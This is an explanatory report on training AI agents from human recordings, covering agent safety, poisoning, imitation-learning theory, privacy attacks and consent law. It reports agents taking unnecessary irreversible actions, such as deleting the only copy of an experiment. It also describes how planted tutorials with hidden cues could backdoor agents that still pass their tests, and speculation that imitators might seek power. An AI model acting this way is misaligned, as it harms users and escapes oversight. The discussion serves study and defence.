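This experiment did not involve unsafe working practices, and there is little direct evidence about them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent trained to copy demonstrations is limited by their quality, and suggests that reinforcement learning with reliable rewards can improve on the demonstrations.

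Rewarding agents for finishing the task is not enough to prevent unsafe behaviour, though. Rahman and colleagues' safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, all of them unnecessary and 75% irreversible. Some occurred in runs that counted as successes. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The audit doesn't show that the agents learned this from people, but it does show that agents rewarded for results can still take dangerous shortcuts. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so automatic checks need to be more sophisticated than that.

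### Tutorials planted to mislead

Anyone can upload a tutorial, including somebody who wants agents to misbehave. Deliberately adding misleading examples to training data is called poisoning.

An agent trained to imitate recordings learns each action mainly from recordings of similar situations, so even one video among the 39,000 used in VideoAgentTrek could matter. If only 20 genuine tutorials cover an obscure accounting program, 20 false ones would make up half of the tutorials the agent learns from. If the false tutorials show the unsafe step only alongside an unusual cue, the agent might behave normally in every ordinary test.

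VideoAgentTrek filtered videos for a visible cursor, English captions and a steady picture, all of which a dishonest tutorial can have. Task scores also offer little protection, because an agent could weaken a security setting while completing its task and still pass a test that checks only the task.

Agents that look up videos while they work are more exposed, because a single misleading video could affect them without any retraining. Randomly chosen videos made no difference to OpenAI's o3 in experiments by Song and colleagues, so irrelevant videos may do little harm, but an attacker would design a planted video to look relevant.

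*UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a computer-use agent that follows human demonstrations, offers a partial defence. Its developers trained the agent to follow demonstrations that matched the live screen, correct those that matched only in part, and ignore irrelevant ones. This should protect it from instructions that don't match the screen, but not from a harmful procedure that matches at every step.

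Developers can also trace bad behaviour to the recordings that caused it. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was on top. In the recordings, each movement appeared more often with one background colour, so the robot could learn to choose its movement by the colour. A method called Cupid identified the misleading recordings, and the robot succeeded 84% of the time after the team rebalanced the data. Another method, Demo-SCORE, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause.

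The misleading pattern in that test was deliberate, but nobody had tried to hide it. Tracing also works only after somebody has noticed a failure, and an attacker would try to keep anyone from noticing. So it is hard to say how many planted videos a real attack would need, or how often developers would catch it.

### Footage that nobody has watched

Agents can learn harmful skills even from recordings that nobody planted. A large web collection could include videos of people breaking into accounts, getting round software licences or driving recklessly. Watching the 11 million hours in Standard Intelligence's collection would take one person about 5,500 years of full-time work, so most of the screening has to be automatic.

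Suppose 0.1% of such a collection is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful footage but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Hours removed | Hours kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,450 | 550 |
| Harmless | about 110,000 | about 10.9 million |

The filter removes most of the harmful footage while discarding only about 1% of the collection. But more than 90% of what it removes is harmless, and much of that probably resembles the harmful material. For example, the filter would remove a larger share of tutorials on computer security than of tutorials on spreadsheets.

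Filtering out harmful recordings also doesn't remove every ability an agent could misuse. Filling in a login form and changing the bank details on a supplier's record are ordinary office tasks, but an agent that has learned both could use them for fraud. Whether an action is harmful depends on context. Yue and colleagues' data include shooting games such as *DOOM* and *Call of Duty*, where firing at other characters is usually the right move, so a filter for violence would remove recordings of the skill the team wanted to teach.

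Removing mistakes causes a different problem. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* attributes part of screen agents' weakness to training only on successful runs, so a filter that deletes every failed or untidy recording would also delete examples of people recovering from errors, making compounding error worse. Developers could keep the mistakes and label them as mistakes, but a person or model would have to recognise them first.

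### Is imitation a comparatively safe way to build agents?

Despite these problems, some researchers consider imitation safer than reinforcement learning. An agent that seeks reward may find methods that no person would use, whereas one that imitates people accurately should do something catastrophic about as rarely as people do.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned this intuition into a theorem about an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. For each action a, it uses the lowest probability that any of those models gives:

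π_imitator(a | h) = min over π′ of π′(a | h)

where h is everything that has happened so far. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator.

Suppose one model of the clerk gives "save" a probability of 0.9 and "ring the supplier" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it saves the invoice 60% of the time, rings the supplier 10% of the time and asks the clerk the remaining 30% of the time. As it learns which model is right, it asks less often.

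Cohen and colleagues proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator were in charge remains unlikely when the imitator takes over. Unlike earlier theory, the proof doesn't assume that the agent can start again after a disaster. In a simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in roughly 12,300 requests, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

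The guarantee holds only if one of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often infeasible. The bound is also so loose that, with the settings in the restaurant example, it is useful only for events whose probability has more than 20 million trillion zeros after the decimal point, although the simulated imitator did far better. Finally, the demonstrator has to be available to answer questions, which rules out most passive recordings.

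Even a perfect version would preserve common bad practice, because the theorem covers only events that are unlikely when the demonstrator acts. If clerks skip a check 30% of the time, the theorem does not cover an agent skipping it too.

The argument from human conduct is stronger for extreme disasters. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, observe that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.

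Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, questions how reliable imitation is. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions will probably learn a similar planning process. It won't be identical, and a small difference could matter a great deal. For instance, a person might plan only a few weeks ahead, while the model learns a simpler version with no time limit. Such a planner could seek resources or influence that the person would never have wanted. Krueger is very uncertain how serious this is, and accepts that an approximate copy may be good enough.

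Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit all of its training data. No person plans without limits, so a model of an unlimited planner would predict people badly, and training would correct it. They argue that if a slightly different model fits better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably find it.

This is a good answer wherever the recordings distinguish a limited planner from an unlimited one. But a log of invoice corrections contains only short tasks, in which the two might act alike. There are also no recordings of a person who suddenly gained power over everyone else, so a model in that position would have to extrapolate from very different situations. Both sides rely on theoretical arguments, and no experiment has settled the matter.

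Few developers stop at imitation. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent needed reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, and a penalty for straying from the policy it had learned by imitation helped it keep its skills. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty does not reliably keep an agent's conduct close to human conduct when the original policy is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious predictor gives some probability to many strange actions, so a reward-seeking agent can choose one of them with only a small penalty.

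## Does removing names and faces protect the people recorded?

Removing names and faces makes people harder to recognise at a glance, but it rarely makes a recording of their work anonymous. An agent has to learn from details such as how a person moves, what they type or which drugs a patient received, and those same details can identify people. They can be exposed if somebody gets hold of the stored recordings, or if a model trained on the recordings reveals what they contained.

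### Blurring faces in workplace video

*RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of 10,000 hours of video from employees in 11 countries who wore a six-camera hat during their normal paid shifts. The cameras also filmed customers, co-workers and passers-by, and sometimes the wearer in a mirror. Before releasing the video, the team ran a face detector on every frame and blurred what it found.

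Ordinary face detectors are trained on photographs taken at eye level, but a camera on a hat often films faces from above, at the distorted edge of the picture. A standard detector found only 25% of 1,336 faces in test recordings. The team's own detector, trained on about 1,000 hours of RoboCap video, found 77% overall and 51% of the smallest faces. Other software then tracks each face through the video and blurs it in neighbouring frames where the detector missed it, so the final share of blurred faces should be higher.

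A more sensitive setting would have found 88% of faces but made four times as many false detections. In this kind of video, a false detection often blurs the hands or the object they are holding, which a robot needs to learn from. Even at the setting the team chose, the detector makes about 1.5 false detections per second for each camera.

Hughes and colleagues call their blur irreversible because they distribute only the blurred frames, but other research casts doubt on this. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reported that neural networks could identify faces blurred with YouTube's own tool more than half the time from a set of 40 people, compared with 2.5% for guessing. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can partly undo Gaussian blur as developers usually implement it. RoboCap-10k uses Gaussian blur, which was the least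 private of the four methods the paper compared. Replacing faces with large pixels, with or without random noise, protected privacy better and still left the images useful for training.

Blurring faces in training recordings seems to affect a robot's performance very little. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to work alongside a person, then retrained it on the same recordings with the faces blurred. On each of six tasks, the number of successes in 20 trials changed by at most one. The robot relied on people's posture and arm movements. Blurring might reduce performance more on a task that depends on where someone is looking.

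### Recognising people without their faces

Software can recognise the same person in two videos by their clothing, build or way of walking. *ReGenHuman* (2026), a paper on replacing people's whole appearance in video, notes that this software works even when the face is perfectly hidden. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes how conventional gait recognition reduces the person in each frame to a silhouette or skeleton points and compares how these move.

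In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information survives when software replaces the whole person. Their system replaces each person in a video with a generated one who does the same things but has different clothes, skin tone and apparent age. To simulate an attack, the team took pictures of a person from the first part of an original clip and searched for that person in the last parts of 50 anonymised clips, where guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

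In the original video, recognition by appearance found the right clip 95% of the time. Replacing the person cut this to 24.5%. After the replacement, face recognition succeeded only 4.9% of the time, but gait recognition still succeeded 42.6% of the time. To preserve the action, the system fits each new person into the original person's outline, which keeps much of the body's shape and movement. An attacker with footage from a different day would probably do worse, because both parts of each test came from the same clip.

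Replacing whole bodies also removes some information about what people are doing. In *StablePrivacy* (2026), a network trained to recognise actions was 81.3% accurate with the original videos and 77.5% accurate with anonymised ones. The loss was smaller than it would have been without the scenery, since a network can use the grass to identify golf. With the background blacked out, accuracy fell from 64.1% with the original people to 58.0% with anonymised ones. The loss could be greater for a robot that has to copy fine finger movements, because performing an action requires more detail than naming it.

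### What a worn camera reveals about its wearer

A camera on someone's head rarely films their face, but it films their hands and surroundings all day. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoPrivacy*, tested whether such footage is enough to identify the wearer. They used two existing datasets of activities filmed both from the wearer's viewpoint and from outside. Given a first-person clip, a network had to find another video of the same wearer.

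| Video to find | Guessing | Network without special training | Network trained for the task | Trained network on the second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another first-person clip | 0.6% | 4.9% | 81% | 72% |
| A clip filmed from outside | 0.6% | 7.3% | 50% | 45% |

An attacker therefore needs labelled training video, which a company that films its own staff could easily have. If the company also had security cameras, it could use their footage to identify who made first-person recordings. The background may explain some of the matches, since the best trained network also found another clip from the same place 89% of the time.

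Without special training, the best models on the benchmark inferred the wearer's age group with 80% accuracy, but always guessing the most common group would have been right for 79% of the clips. The models did somewhat better than such guessing on gender (73% against 61%) and race (65% against 54%).

### Medical records without names

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows two ways of de-identifying records. *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the federal health department (HHS), explains both.

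- Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers and dates more precise than the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.
- Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert uses statistical methods to establish that the risk of identification is very small.

HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts health data once it has been de-identified by either of the rule's two methods, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*. The US Department of Health and Human Services accepts that some risk of re-identification remains, which it describes as very small but "not zero" in a passage quoted in TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*.

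Deleting dates would make records useless for learning treatment policies, because the order and timing of treatment matter. The AI Clinician, for example, worked in four-hour steps. The MIMIC intensive-care databases therefore shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which hides the real dates but keeps the intervals between them. Someone who knows that a colleague went back to hospital after 17 days and again after 40 might still recognise the record.

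In the classic linkage attack, in the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney found the hospital records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by matching the date of birth, sex and postcode in supposedly anonymous records with a public list of voters. Safe Harbor now requires removing full dates of birth and at least the last two of a postcode's five digits, but a rare condition can narrow the search just as effectively.

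Suppose a database covers 50,000 patients over ten years, and an attacker knows a patient's sex, five-year age band and year of admission. With 15 age bands, there are 2 × 15 × 10 = 300 combinations, so an average of about 167 patients share each one. If the attacker also knows that the patient has a condition affecting one person in 1,000, we expect about 0.17 other patients to match, so the record is probably unique.

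It is harder to remove names and other identifying details from free-text notes than from tables, and the notes are often the only place doctors record their reasons. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a trained model found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while older tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%. The trained model had learned from a different collection of notes, so hospitals need to test these tools on their own notes.

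### Masking screens and keystrokes

Logging software can skip anything typed into a password field and mask patterns such as card numbers. But *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that screenshots can also contain private messages, medical records and confidential procedures, and that whether something is private depends on the task and on who will see it. Fixed detectors miss such distinctions. For example, a filter that looks for card numbers would not mask a clerk's holiday plans.

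Masking too much can make a recording useless. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) tested an agent using a phone with private information on the screen covered, and every level of masking affected how many tasks the agent completed. The experiment didn't test training on masked recordings, but the difficulty is similar. If black boxes cover the totals on the clerk's screen, a learner can't see that the new total matches the purchase order.

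Realistic substitutes can preserve this link. For example, software could replace 1,520 with 2,380, as long as it finds and changes every copy of the number, including those on the invoice, on the purchase order and in the record of the keys the clerk pressed.

A log with no readable text can still help identify the typist if it records the timing of each key press, because people differ in how long they hold keys and how quickly they move between them. TypeNet, a typing-recognition network from 2021, had an error rate of 2.2% on physical keyboards when set to reject the right person as often as it accepted the wrong one. If an attacker used it to compare an anonymous log with the typing of 500 employees, it would wrongly match about 11 of them, so the attacker could narrow the search to a short list but not to one person.

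Removing the timings would prevent this attack. It should reduce performance only a little for agents that look at one screenshot per step, but more for a model like FDM-1, which uses continuous video to learn when to press each key.

### When a trained model reveals its data

Deleting the recordings after training doesn't remove every risk, because the model may have memorised some of them, meaning that it can reproduce specific details and not just the general pattern. In an extraction attack, someone recovers those details by prompting the model. A policy that only chooses drug doses is unlikely to reveal a name, but a language model or a computer-use agent can write one.

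In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system to diagnose patients. Training raised its accuracy from 48.6% to 54.8%. When the team gave the model the opening of each training record to continue, it reproduced 3,192 identifying details, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

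The team had deliberately left these details in the records to measure how much the model would memorise, so the result doesn't show what happens after proper de-identification. An attacker would also need part of a patient's record to use as a prompt. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of a record, the model copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from it in 2.3% of responses. With the first 500 tokens, it did so in 28%. Some of this was standard wording, because the model produced matches this long in 7% of its responses to the longer prompts before it was trained on the records.

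De-identification would have removed most of the names and dates but left other sensitive details. When the team read 200 responses that overlapped with the records, they found 98 sensitive details outside the standard identifier categories, such as histories of substance use and which relative had supplied the patient's medical history. They also found 30 standard identifiers that their automatic detector had missed.

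*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) reports more reassuring results for a model trained on sequences of medical codes, instead of written notes, from de-identified MIMIC records. Given only a patient's age, the model almost never came close to revealing a sensitive diagnosis. But given the first 50 codes of a record, it predicted some patients' mental health diagnoses, usually correctly.

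A good model should predict HIV from certain blood results, just as a doctor would suspect it, so a correct prediction isn't necessarily a leak. To test for memorisation, the team changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction changed. A prediction that appears only at the patient's exact age probably means the model has memorised that individual. In the two examples the team presents in detail, the predictions stayed much the same at nearby ages. But the model also linked two rare codes to sensitive conditions, and the team considers people with rare diagnoses to be at higher risk.

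### Testing whether a recording was used

Membership inference is a more limited attack, in which someone who already has a recording finds out whether a model was trained on it. If the training data came from one clinic's patients, for example, a positive result would reveal that the person in the recording had been treated there.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether an attacker could identify the demonstrations used to train models that turn pictures and written instructions into robot movements. They trained each model on half of a set of simulated demonstrations and held back the rest. One attack compared the model's movements with the recorded ones, since a model should more closely match demonstrations it was trained on. Given one demonstration from each half, this attack gave the higher score to the one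 used in training at least 97% of the time on average for both main models, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models had trained many times on only about 200 demonstrations, which favoured the attacker. A model trained on millions of hours of video may retain less about each recording, but the team didn't test one. People could also use the attack to check whether a company had trained on their recordings without permission.

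Defending against the attack made the robots less capable. Adding noise to the robot's movements or rounding them hid the difference between the two halves but sharply reduced task success. Randomly switching off parts of the network worked better. It lowered the attack's score on single movements from about 92% to 72%, while the share of tasks the robot completed fell only from roughly 70% to 67%.

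A trained agent's behaviour can also reveal private information about a person without revealing any particular recording. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security and privacy, describes research in which anyone who could run a robot personalised for one user could infer that user's preferences from its behaviour. Similarly, a manager might learn how often a clerk skips approvals by watching an agent trained only on that clerk's logs.

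Models that generate video could in principle reproduce footage of the people in their training data. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) recounts how researchers have extracted near-copies of training pictures from image generators, but most of that research covers still images. *VMDT* (2025) compared the output of several video generators with clips from a common training set and found no verbatim copying. However, a model trained repeatedly on a few hours of footage from one workplace might memorise more than one trained on millions of varied clips.

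### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy parameter ε limits how much more likely including one person's data can make any result. The second parameter, δ, is a very small allowance for exceptions to that limit.

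Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the clerk's logs were in the training data. If δ is zero, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Attacker's highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

A large ε therefore guarantees very little, although the model may leak much less than the limit allows. The guarantee also depends on what the developers count as one person's data. If they set ε at 0.1 for each recording and the clerk appears in 100 recordings, the guarantee for the clerk is only ε = 10.

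Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence at every step of training and adding random noise. The noise most affects what the model could have learned from only a few people. For example, the standard way of publishing a count with ε = 0.1 adds noise with an average size of 10. This hardly matters for a drug that 5,000 patients received, but it hides almost everything about one that eight received. Treatment policies are already unreliable for rarely used treatments, and the noise would make them worse.

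Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about a group. If a model shows that clerks at one firm often skip approvals, people may draw conclusions about a clerk whose logs were never in the data.

### Keeping the recordings where they are

In federated training, each hospital or company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the model's changes to a central server, which combines them. This avoids creating one large store of recordings that somebody could steal. But the finished model can still memorise the recordings it was trained on, and the changes can reveal information about the recordings unless the developers protect them. Planted or mislabelled recordings are also harder to find when nobody can inspect the whole collection.

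A secure research environment lets approved researchers work with the data on a controlled computer without taking a copy. This would have helped the students in Duke's campus footage, which researchers kept using after the university withdrew it. People recorded for HABIT can ask to have their data removed, but according to their consent form, nobody can recall copies others have already downloaded.

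The environment has to provide enough computing power for training, which is expensive for video. Its rules may also exclude the best tools. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* points out that the strongest language models run on their providers' servers, and that data agreements often forbid sending clinical notes there. If researchers can take a trained model out of the environment, they can also take out anything it has memorised.

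### Synthetic records, tracks and poses

Another option is to train a generator on the real records and give agent developers only the synthetic records it produces. The generator can memorise patients too, so synthetic records aren't automatically private. They may also leave out unusual cases. The model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested generated patient histories in which rare codes appeared less often than in the real records. A treatment policy trained on such histories would have even fewer examples of the patients for whom doctors most need evidence.

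Developers can delete video footage and keep only the movements extracted from it. ViBe's simulated drivers learned from the positions of cars on a map, so they needed no pictures of the people inside. A car's recorded path can still reveal where someone lives if it starts at their house every morning, but paths that cover a single roundabout reveal much less.

Manual work is harder, because a robot has to learn from detailed body movements. RoboCap-10k includes the positions of the wearer's head and the joints of both hands in every frame, so its developers could have released those measurements without the video. This would have hidden faces, workplaces and documents on desks, but also the objects in the wearers' hands, so a robot would have had to learn a grip without seeing what it was for.

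The measurements would not necessarily be anonymous either. Gait recognition can work from skeleton points alone, and *EgoPrivacy* cites earlier research that identified camera wearers by how they moved their heads. Developers could smooth the movements to hide such habits, but smoothing removes small movements that a robot may need when learning to solder or sew.

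## Whose permission is needed to train on records and online video?

Removing names rarely makes a recording anonymous, so developers usually need another justification for training on it, most obviously the consent of the people recorded. Consent is hard to get for passive data because developers usually decide what to use it for after it has been recorded. A clerk whose employer logged keystrokes in 2023 could not have agreed to their use in training an invoice agent that nobody had thought of yet. By the time a developer has the idea, the clerk may have changed jobs, and de-identification may have removed the contact details needed to ask.

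Recordings also capture people who were not doing the work, such as the customers in RoboCap-10k's video. A tutorial about an email program may show messages from people who have never heard of the video. The person making the recording cannot consent for them.

If someone withdraws permission after a model has been trained on their recording, the company can delete the recording, but this doesn't remove its influence on the model. The only sure way to do that is usually to retrain the model without the recording.

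### Four views of what counts as permission

Some people argue for specific consent, in which each person agrees to a described use. A patient might let researchers study Covid with her records but object to a company training a commercial product on them, and she can make that distinction only if she is asked about each use. The main objections are that asking everyone is often impossible and that people who agree may differ from those who don't.

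Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a stigmatised condition. If 40% of those 1,000 refuse to let their records be used for training, and only 5% of the other patients do, the hospital can still use about 95% of its records but loses 40% of those from patients with the condition. The condition also looks rarer than it is, at 0.63% of the remaining patients instead of 1%. A treatment policy trained on these records would be least reliable for patients with the condition, who had the most reason to refuse.

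Under broad consent, people agree in advance to a type of use, such as health research approved by an ethics committee. This respects the choice of people who want to help with research that nobody can describe yet. But the broader the description, the less people know about what they have agreed to, as the mention of product improvement in Ring's terms showed.

An opt-out system uses everyone's data unless they refuse. It costs far less than asking each person, keeps most of the records, and still lets people with strong objections stay out. But silence isn't evidence of agreement unless people know they have a choice, and many of the students filmed at Duke may not have known.

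The remaining view is that a sufficiently valuable project may not need individual permission if an independent committee approves it. Patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients, so it seems fair that they contribute in turn. A committee can also examine a project more closely than a patient skimming a consent form. This justification depends on the committee being independent and the project staying within the purpose it approved.

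These views can be combined. For example, a committee may approve a project and still require an opt-out. The dispute over a model called Foresight shows how much can go wrong even with several safeguards in place.

### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records from about 57 million people in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records ran from November 2018 to December 2023 and contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types. The events included procedures and medications, so predicting the next one partly means predicting what a doctor will do.

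The case for the project rested on public benefit. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* suggested that the model could identify chances to intervene early and perhaps save lives. NHS England said that whole-population records would let researchers study minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets tend to miss. It also described strict controls, under which the data and the trained model stayed in a secure research environment and the companies supplying the computing power had no access to either.

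The objection was about purpose, because family doctors (GPs) had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported in June 2025 that the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that anyone was training an AI model on it. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". GPs have a legal stake as well as a professional one. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice is the data controller for its patients' records. A data controller decides why and how to use personal data, and is responsible for it.

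The project did have approval, as one of dozens under a single agreement between the NHS and a group of universities, led by the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Merron (2025) said that each project needed the consent of an oversight board and of the NHS representative on it. But in a second answer, *Medical Records*, Merron (2025) acknowledged that the independent advisory groups had reviewed only the overall agreement, not the individual projects. Reviewers who approved a programme of Covid studies in 2020 would have had little reason to consider a generative model of the whole population's health.

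Whether Foresight was a Covid project is debatable. Its registered title refers to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and hospital admissions and vaccinations matter to Covid research. But the publicity described a general tool for predicting illness and planning services.

It was also unclear who could refuse. According to DESIblitz, the NHS left out people who had told their GP not to share their data, but other opt-outs did not apply because the data were de-identified. A spokesperson told the outlet that data protection law would not apply either, because the data were anonymised. The campaign group medConfidential disputes this in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), maintaining that the records are still personal data and that the Information Commissioner agrees. If they are personal data, the reason for disregarding the other opt-outs looks much weaker.

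NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed the project, and its web page still lists it as paused. The fullest account of what happened next is medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to the project's leaders. It reports that the Information Commissioner accepted Foresight as a Covid project and treated NHS England as the data controller, but found that HDR UK hadn't followed NHS England's rules. The Commissioner's report does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check this account.

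In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, and had begun to measure its predictions. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential reasonably asks what evidence supported the early publicity. It also says that nobody has since submitted Foresight to the independent advisory group, although that group reviewed eight other projects from the same programme, most of which needed improvements.

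None of these accounts describes a leak, and the secure environment seems to have prevented one. But keeping the records secure does not show whether the researchers should have been using them for this purpose.

### What changed for English patients in 2026

The government has since widened the permitted uses of the GP data, with a different safeguard. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) explains that new rules issued in February require it to share the Covid-era data for other health research under certain conditions, mainly that the patient has consented to take part in the study. Under NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service*, a consultee can advise on whether an adult who lacks the capacity to decide would have wanted to join.

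Doctors' representatives still objected that nobody had asked patients about repurposing the dataset, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The health department replied that it would share data only with a patient's explicit consent. The new rules therefore could not support a general-purpose successor to Foresight, because most of the 57 million people have never joined a study.

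Patients may also react to a loss of trust by withdrawing from data sharing altogether. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. The minister, James Frith, blamed mistrust not of Foresight but of Palantir, an American data company that works for the NHS. The additional opt-outs are only about 0.1% of 57 million, too few to harm most research by themselves. But a patient who opts out because they distrust one company may also withdraw from studies they would have supported.

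### The European opt-out

The European Union has chosen an opt-out for the whole bloc. Its European Health Data Space regulation sets up national bodies that can give researchers and companies access to health records for purposes other than treating the patient, including training and testing AI systems. The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025 (European Commission, *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*), but most of the rules on this secondary use apply only from March 2029 (McCann FitzGerald, *EHDS Regulation*).

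EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* reproduces the text. Under Article 71, anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. Several limits make the right weaker than it sounds:

- An opt-out covers only permits issued afterwards. If a developer already has a permit, it can go on using the person's records under that permit.
- The opt-out applies only where someone can identify the person's records in the dataset, and a hospital that no longer needs to know whose records it holds doesn't have to find out.
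- A country may let public health bodies, or others acting for them, use the records of people who opted out. They must need the data for certain purposes, such as important public-interest research, and have no other timely and effective way to get them.

An opt-out applies in the country that provided the care and does not automatically carry over to others, according to *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026). Someone who lives in Belgium and had an operation in Spain might have to opt out in both countries. The guideline isn't binding, and each country will design its own system. Some may let patients choose between types of use, for example by accepting university research but refusing commercial training.

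Besides the opt-out, the regulation requires developers to work in a secure environment that logs what they do, and allows them to download only non-personal data. A trained model may have memorised patients' details, so an access body would need to test it before release, but the available tests are still imperfect. medConfidential proposes a simpler rule for England, under which researchers could take out their findings but not the model.

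### Dinerstein v. Google

In the United States, patients have found it hard even to get a court to consider such disputes. According to Judge Pallmeyer's district court opinion in *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*, the university gave Google the de-identified records of every adult treated at its hospital from January 2010 to June 2016. The partners wanted to train models that could predict patients' needs and reduce readmissions. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in 2015, sued on behalf of all the patients.

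He pointed to a privacy notice and to an authorisation he had signed on admission, and argued that the university had broken its promise of confidentiality. His claims, listed in Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), included breach of contract, consumer fraud and invasion of privacy. The university's agreement with Google restricted what Google could do with the records and banned it from trying to identify anyone.

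The federal appeals court in Chicago ended the case in July 2023. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, and Dinerstein had not plausibly alleged one. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) linked this failure to the removal of identifying details from the records.

The appeals court therefore did not decide whether the university had kept its promise. This approach is defensible, because courts exist to resolve real injuries and a patient whom nobody has identified may have suffered no practical harm. But it treats identification as the only injury that counts, so someone who objects to helping a company build a product has no claim, however clear the original promise was. The ruling leaves open lawsuits in state courts, which set their own rules on standing, and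 action by regulators, who don't need to show that they were injured.

### Three sets of rights in an online video

Posting a video publicly does not give everyone permission to train on it. A single tutorial can involve the rights of its maker, the website and the people who appear in it.

| Who may object | On what basis | What the uploader's permission changes |
|---|---|---|
| The uploader | Copyright in the video | Removes this objection, if the uploader owns all the material |
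| The platform | Its terms of use and technical barriers to downloading | Usually nothing, unless the platform has agreed |
| People shown | Privacy and data protection law | Usually nothing |

Copyright covers the video but not the method it demonstrates. Anyone may watch a tutorial on correcting an invoice and then correct invoices the same way. An inverse dynamics model is meant to extract this unprotected part, the sequence of clicks and keystrokes. But the developer normally has to copy the whole video first, and that copying needs a licence or a legal exception.

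In the United States, the relevant exception to copyright is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They have not settled how fair use applies to generative AI. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for companies that had trained language models on books. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of market harm, and warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

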